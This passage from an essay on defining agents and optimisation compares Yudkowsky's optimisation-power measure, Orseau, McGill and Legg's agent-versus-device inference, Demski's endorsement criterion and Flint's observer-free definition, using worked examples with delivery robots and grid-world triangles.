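Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2013 result on self-referential probability, earlier proposed a measure that concerns aims. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a baseline, which gives their probabilities if nothing is steering towards any of them. If p is the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as the one that happened, the optimisation power in bits is

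log₂(1/p).

Suppose a robot leaves a parcel on one of eight doorsteps, and the closer the parcel is to Ana's house, the better. The robot leaves it on her own doorstep. Ana thinks a machine wandering at random would be equally likely to stop at any of the eight, so the outcome is in the top eighth of her baseline and counts as 3 bits. Ben knows the street slopes down to her house and half of all runaway machines end up there, so for him the outcome is in the top half and counts as 1 bit. They agree on what the robot did and what counts as success, but they use different baselines.

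The ordering is supposed to belong to the system, but the observer usually has to infer it and can easily cheat. *Defining optimization* notes that we could describe any system as aiming at exactly what happened. If thirty coin tosses give a random-looking sequence, for example, we could say that the coin wanted that sequence. Yudkowsky replies that talk of aims must shorten our description of events. Stating the coin's supposed goal takes as long as listing the tosses, so we gain nothing by it, nor by saying that a coin which always lands heads wants to land heads. Describing a system by its aims is useful when we can predict the result but not the steps.

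Yudkowsky calls this "an epistemic criterion more than a physical one". A sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as we predict the parts of a machine, without needing to take Dennett's intentional stance towards them. People also give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even one a chimpanzee could never find, because their baseline already includes a good deal of human intelligence.

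More bits don't always make an optimiser more likely. A reader gave the example of a 10-bit outcome, which would happen by chance once in 1,024 trials. If we know that any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, this outcome is evidence that there isn't one. To judge whether something has an aim, we also need to know how likely its behaviour would be if it had one.

### Agent or device

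Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this comparison in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a "device" by how it responds to its inputs and an "agent" by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by assuming it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network that plays the board game Go is much simpler to describe as an agent. It may just react to each position, but a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

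The observer works out how likely the behaviour would be from an agent, averaging over possible goals, and how likely it would be from a device, averaging over possible devices. Suppose the robot's path has a probability of 0.08 if it is an agent and 0.02 if it is a device. With a prior probability of 0.5 for "agent", Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.08) / (0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.80.

An observer who starts with a prior of 0.1 gets

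(0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.31.

These observers would disagree about whether the robot is probably an agent. They agree that an agent would be four times as likely as a device to take the robot's path, but only because they considered the same goals and devices.

Orseau and colleagues always use a prior of one half. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid of squares with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons. A device's move depends on its previous move and what is in the square ahead, which allows more than 100 trillion devices. Both agents and devices can make mistakes. The table gives approximate odds calculated from their published results.

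| Path of the triangle | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | Agent, if goals can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path | Device, if goals can't change | 1 trillion to 1 |

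The observer attributes the random path to a device only because the choice is between a device and an agent, and both explain the path poorly. The roundabout route to a balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, probably because a simple device would have trouble reproducing such a long path.

The last two rows are the most important for our question. They show that the observer's list of possible goals and devices matters much more than her initial confidence. An observer who started at 0.1 would still be overwhelmingly confident, but the verdict reverses if she hasn't allowed for an agent that changes its mind.

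We might try to solve this by including every device that a computer program could describe and giving shorter programs more weight. Orseau and colleagues show that the observer's initial bias fades as she sees more behaviour. But the devices now include programs that work out the best way to reach a goal. Any agent can be described as one of these devices by adding a fixed amount to the program's length, so the evidence for an agent can't grow past a fixed limit. They also consider penalising slow programs. This may penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, so they suggest penalising agents too, by an amount that somebody still has to choose.

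### Whether the observer would copy its choice

Abram Demski, who has written about how agents can reason about a world they are part of, proposed another approach in 2023 because he was dissatisfied with the baseline in Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure your friend's optimisation power, you have to imagine the car turning at random, which you don't expect it to do. You also have to know which part of the world to replace with random behaviour, so you can use the measure to check a guess about where the agent is, but not to find the agent.

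Demski uses the observer's honest beliefs instead, and asks when she would trust the other system. Alice "endorses" Bob's belief about X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p,

where P₁ is her probability and P₂ is his. If Bob has looked at a tossed coin and she hasn't, she will adopt whatever probability he gives. The quotation marks are there because Bob's belief is, for Alice, just another event in the world, which she has learned to interpret as a belief about the coin. Christiano's dominance adds that she must go on trusting Bob whatever she learns about a rival's beliefs.

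Demski extends this to choices. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing a goal if, after learning what he chose, she would make the same choice with that goal as her own. For Demski, this is what it means for her to see Bob as an agent.

Suppose a robot can take any of three streets to the hospital, and Ana has no idea which is fastest. She thinks the robot picks the fastest street 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. If it turns left, her probability that the left street is fastest rises from 1/3 to 0.7. She would turn left too if she were in a hurry, so she endorses the robot as trying to get there quickly. Ben agrees with her about how reliable it is, but he has driven there for years and is 95% sure that the middle street is fastest. After the robot turns left, he is still 87% sure, so he would take the middle street and doesn't endorse the robot's choice.

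It would be strange to conclude that the robot has an aim for Ana but not for Ben. A reader of Demski's essay made the same point about chess: Alice won't copy Bob's moves if she plays better than he does, but he is surely trying to win. Another reader said that children are agents although adults do most things better. Demski replied that children surprise adults often enough in pursuit of their own goals. He also suggested that the observer could judge from a weaker standpoint, with less time or information. Ben would then endorse the robot if he set aside what he knows about the streets. This seems right, but somebody has to decide how much he should set aside, because if he forgets everything, copying a coin toss is as good as any other plan.

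Demski's account also needs some limit on the goals Alice may try out, such as Yudkowsky's requirement that the goal should shorten her description of what happens. Without a limit, her goal could be to end up wherever a stone lands, and she would then copy the stone.

Demski hoped to rank any two systems by which one Alice would still follow after hearing from both, and expected the ranking to be consistent. A reader found a counterexample. Rosa guesses the result of a coin toss correctly 99% of the time and Sam 75% of the time. Tom doesn't report on the coin, but raises a flag whenever Rosa is wrong. Alice follows Rosa over Sam, and Sam over Tom. But she won't follow Rosa when Tom's flag is up, so Rosa doesn't rank above Tom, as a consistent ranking would require.

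### Does the definition describe the system or the observer?

The four proposals take different things from the observer.

| Concept | Taken from the observer | Taken from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Her expectations, and which ways of ascribing beliefs are reasonable | How A and C work, and what they output |
| Optimisation power | The baseline, and usually a guess about the ordering | The outcome |
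| Agent or device | The prior, and the goals and devices she considers | Its inputs and outputs |
| Endorsement | Her beliefs, her skill at choosing and the goal she tries out | Its choices |

One objection is that such a definition describes somebody's ignorance rather than a property of the robot. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay that compares several ways to measure optimisation, led to a long discussion (2023) of this objection. One reader complained that if you write an optimisation program yourself and know where it will end up, it seems to stop being an optimiser, and that somebody who knew everything would never find one. He compared this approach to defining an atom as whatever makes the hypothesis "there is an atom here" predict well.

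A reply in the same discussion gives the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose you give a 1 in 2,048 chance that the room would be tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, that counts as 11 bits. Learning how the robot works doesn't change this number, because the baseline is your estimate for the room without the robot. The number rises if you become surer that the room would have stayed untidy.

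This is a good reply to the complaint about writing the program yourself, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If you knew everything about the room, your baseline probability for a tidy room would be either 0, which gives the robot infinitely many bits, or 1, which gives it none. You get a figure like 11 only if you are uncertain about one room or look at many different rooms.

Looking at many rooms may be better. The reply suggests a controlled experiment, in which someone makes the same mess twice and adds the robot only once. If we did this with 2,048 rooms and found only one tidy without the robot, anyone could check the figure of 11 bits. But the figure would depend on which rooms we chose, since hotel rooms with daily cleaning would give a different result from student bedrooms. Another reader pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and thought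 finding the right baseline was nearly the whole problem.

The other proposals face the objection too. Someone who already has the Go program's list of numbers can predict its moves without mentioning winning, so she may not need the description that makes it an agent. Ben refuses to endorse the delivery robot because he knows more than Ana.

### What if all observers agree?

A defender could say that a system has an aim only if many different observers agree that it does. This works quite well for the triangle that runs in circles, because even an observer who started out thinking it was a million times more likely to be an agent than a device would end up confident that it was a device.

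It can also handle the path between two balloons. An observer who never considered that an agent might change its goal has left out an obvious possibility. Orseau and colleagues show that including this possibility reduces accuracy only slightly when the agent keeps the same goal. This gives us a good reason to prefer an observer who includes it, even if we don't already know that the triangle is an agent.

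Two observers who rank outcomes in the same order can still disagree about which of two robots is the better optimiser, even though neither can assign more bits of optimisation power to the worse of two outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes are good, middling and bad. One robot always gets the middling outcome, and the other gets the good and the bad outcome half the time each. Ana's baseline gives the good outcome a probability of 1/8 and the middling one 3/8, so the good, middling and bad outcomes are worth 3, 1 and 0 bits. The reliable robot therefore averages 1 bit and the erratic one 1.5. Ben's baseline gives the good and middling outcomes 1/8 each, which makes them worth 3 and 2 bits. For him, the reliable robot averages 2 bits and the erratic one still averages 1.5.

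We also have to decide which observers must agree. If we include Yudkowsky's powerful mind, which predicts people as if they were machines, perhaps nobody has aims. If we include only people, they may agree because they share limits or habits, as viewers did when they saw characters in Heider and Simmel's moving triangles. We could choose observers by their memory, computing power and information without first deciding what an agent is, but choosing them by how well they recognise agents would bring back the circularity that threatened Wright's equation.

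Agreement among such observers would still show that observers with those abilities predict the robot better by assuming it has a goal. This remains true after one of them reads the robot's code, just as a mushroom is still poisonous to people after one person becomes immune. But it is a fact about the robot and a kind of observer together. Someone who thinks the wolf expected a rabbit even with nobody around to interpret its behavior will want a definition that doesn't mention observers.

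### Definitions without an observer

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. One of its examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If you overwrite the estimate while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414. Similarly, builders working on a house will replace a wall that somebody removes at night. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest.

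This explains fairly well why Ana took back her answer about the first robot. If we push that robot off its stored route and it steers back, it is an optimising system whose target is the route. But if we move the dog a metre to the left, the robot may run into it, so avoiding the dog isn't a target. We can test this by experiment, without asking how surprised anybody is.

The definition includes much that isn't an agent, such as a tree, or a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Flint accepts this and treats agents as a smaller class within it. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome more obstacles, because the robot will lift the ball over a barrier. A tiny change to the robot's memory could also give it the opposite goal, while no such change to the ball would send it uphill. Flint thinks this kind of changeable target may be close to what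 people mean by an agent.

Flint doesn't think we can generally say which part of a system does the optimising. A person trying to get rich needs a liver, but Flint compares asking whether the liver is an optimiser to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He may be right about livers, but this is less helpful to the council, which asked about the robot alone, not the whole system of robot, dog and pavement. Flint accepts that a robot is often easy to separate from the things it moves, but his definition doesn't depend on that separation.

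Even without an observer, somebody has to choose where the system ends, which disturbances to test and how long to wait. Flint notes that every system eventually runs down, so he suggests setting a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. We also need a way to measure the size of the target set. He excludes a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle, because the target set is no smaller than the set of starting points. The universe tends towards disorder, but he excludes it too, or counts it as extremely weak, because nearly all its possible configurations are already disordered. It is less clear how to treat a target set only slightly smaller than the set of starting points. The measure of size therefore serves some of the same purpose as Yudkowsky's baseline, although it needn't represent anyone's expectations.

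We might want to exclude the ball in the valley because it is too simple. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring" optimisation, and says most people are interested in optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. But if we exclude the ball because it is unsurprising, we have to specify who finds it unsurprising.

One participant in the discussion of optimisation measures proposed using the length of the shortest program that describes a system's state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, and he considered this a fact about the ice that doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. He was still working on how to extend the idea to optimisation. The length depends on the programming language, as it did in the definitions of what Ana would have said, but switching languages changes the length by at most a fixed amount, which matters less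 for larger systems.

Other definitions start from something that has already been identified as a separate entity. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) requires such an entity to have perception, action and goals, which can be of any kind. Its main examples are living organisms, including bacteria. Such a definition is useful once we have agreed where the robot ends and which goals are its own, but Orseau and colleagues either assumed these things or left them to the observer.

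The simplest alternative is a list of features. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) describes a well-known 1995 list by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. An agent in their weak sense acts autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds to its surroundings in good time and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. Their stronger sense adds human-like properties such as belief and intention. The list mentions no judge, but Ana and Ben could disagree about whether a robot that sets off every morning because its clock has reached eight is taking the initiative.
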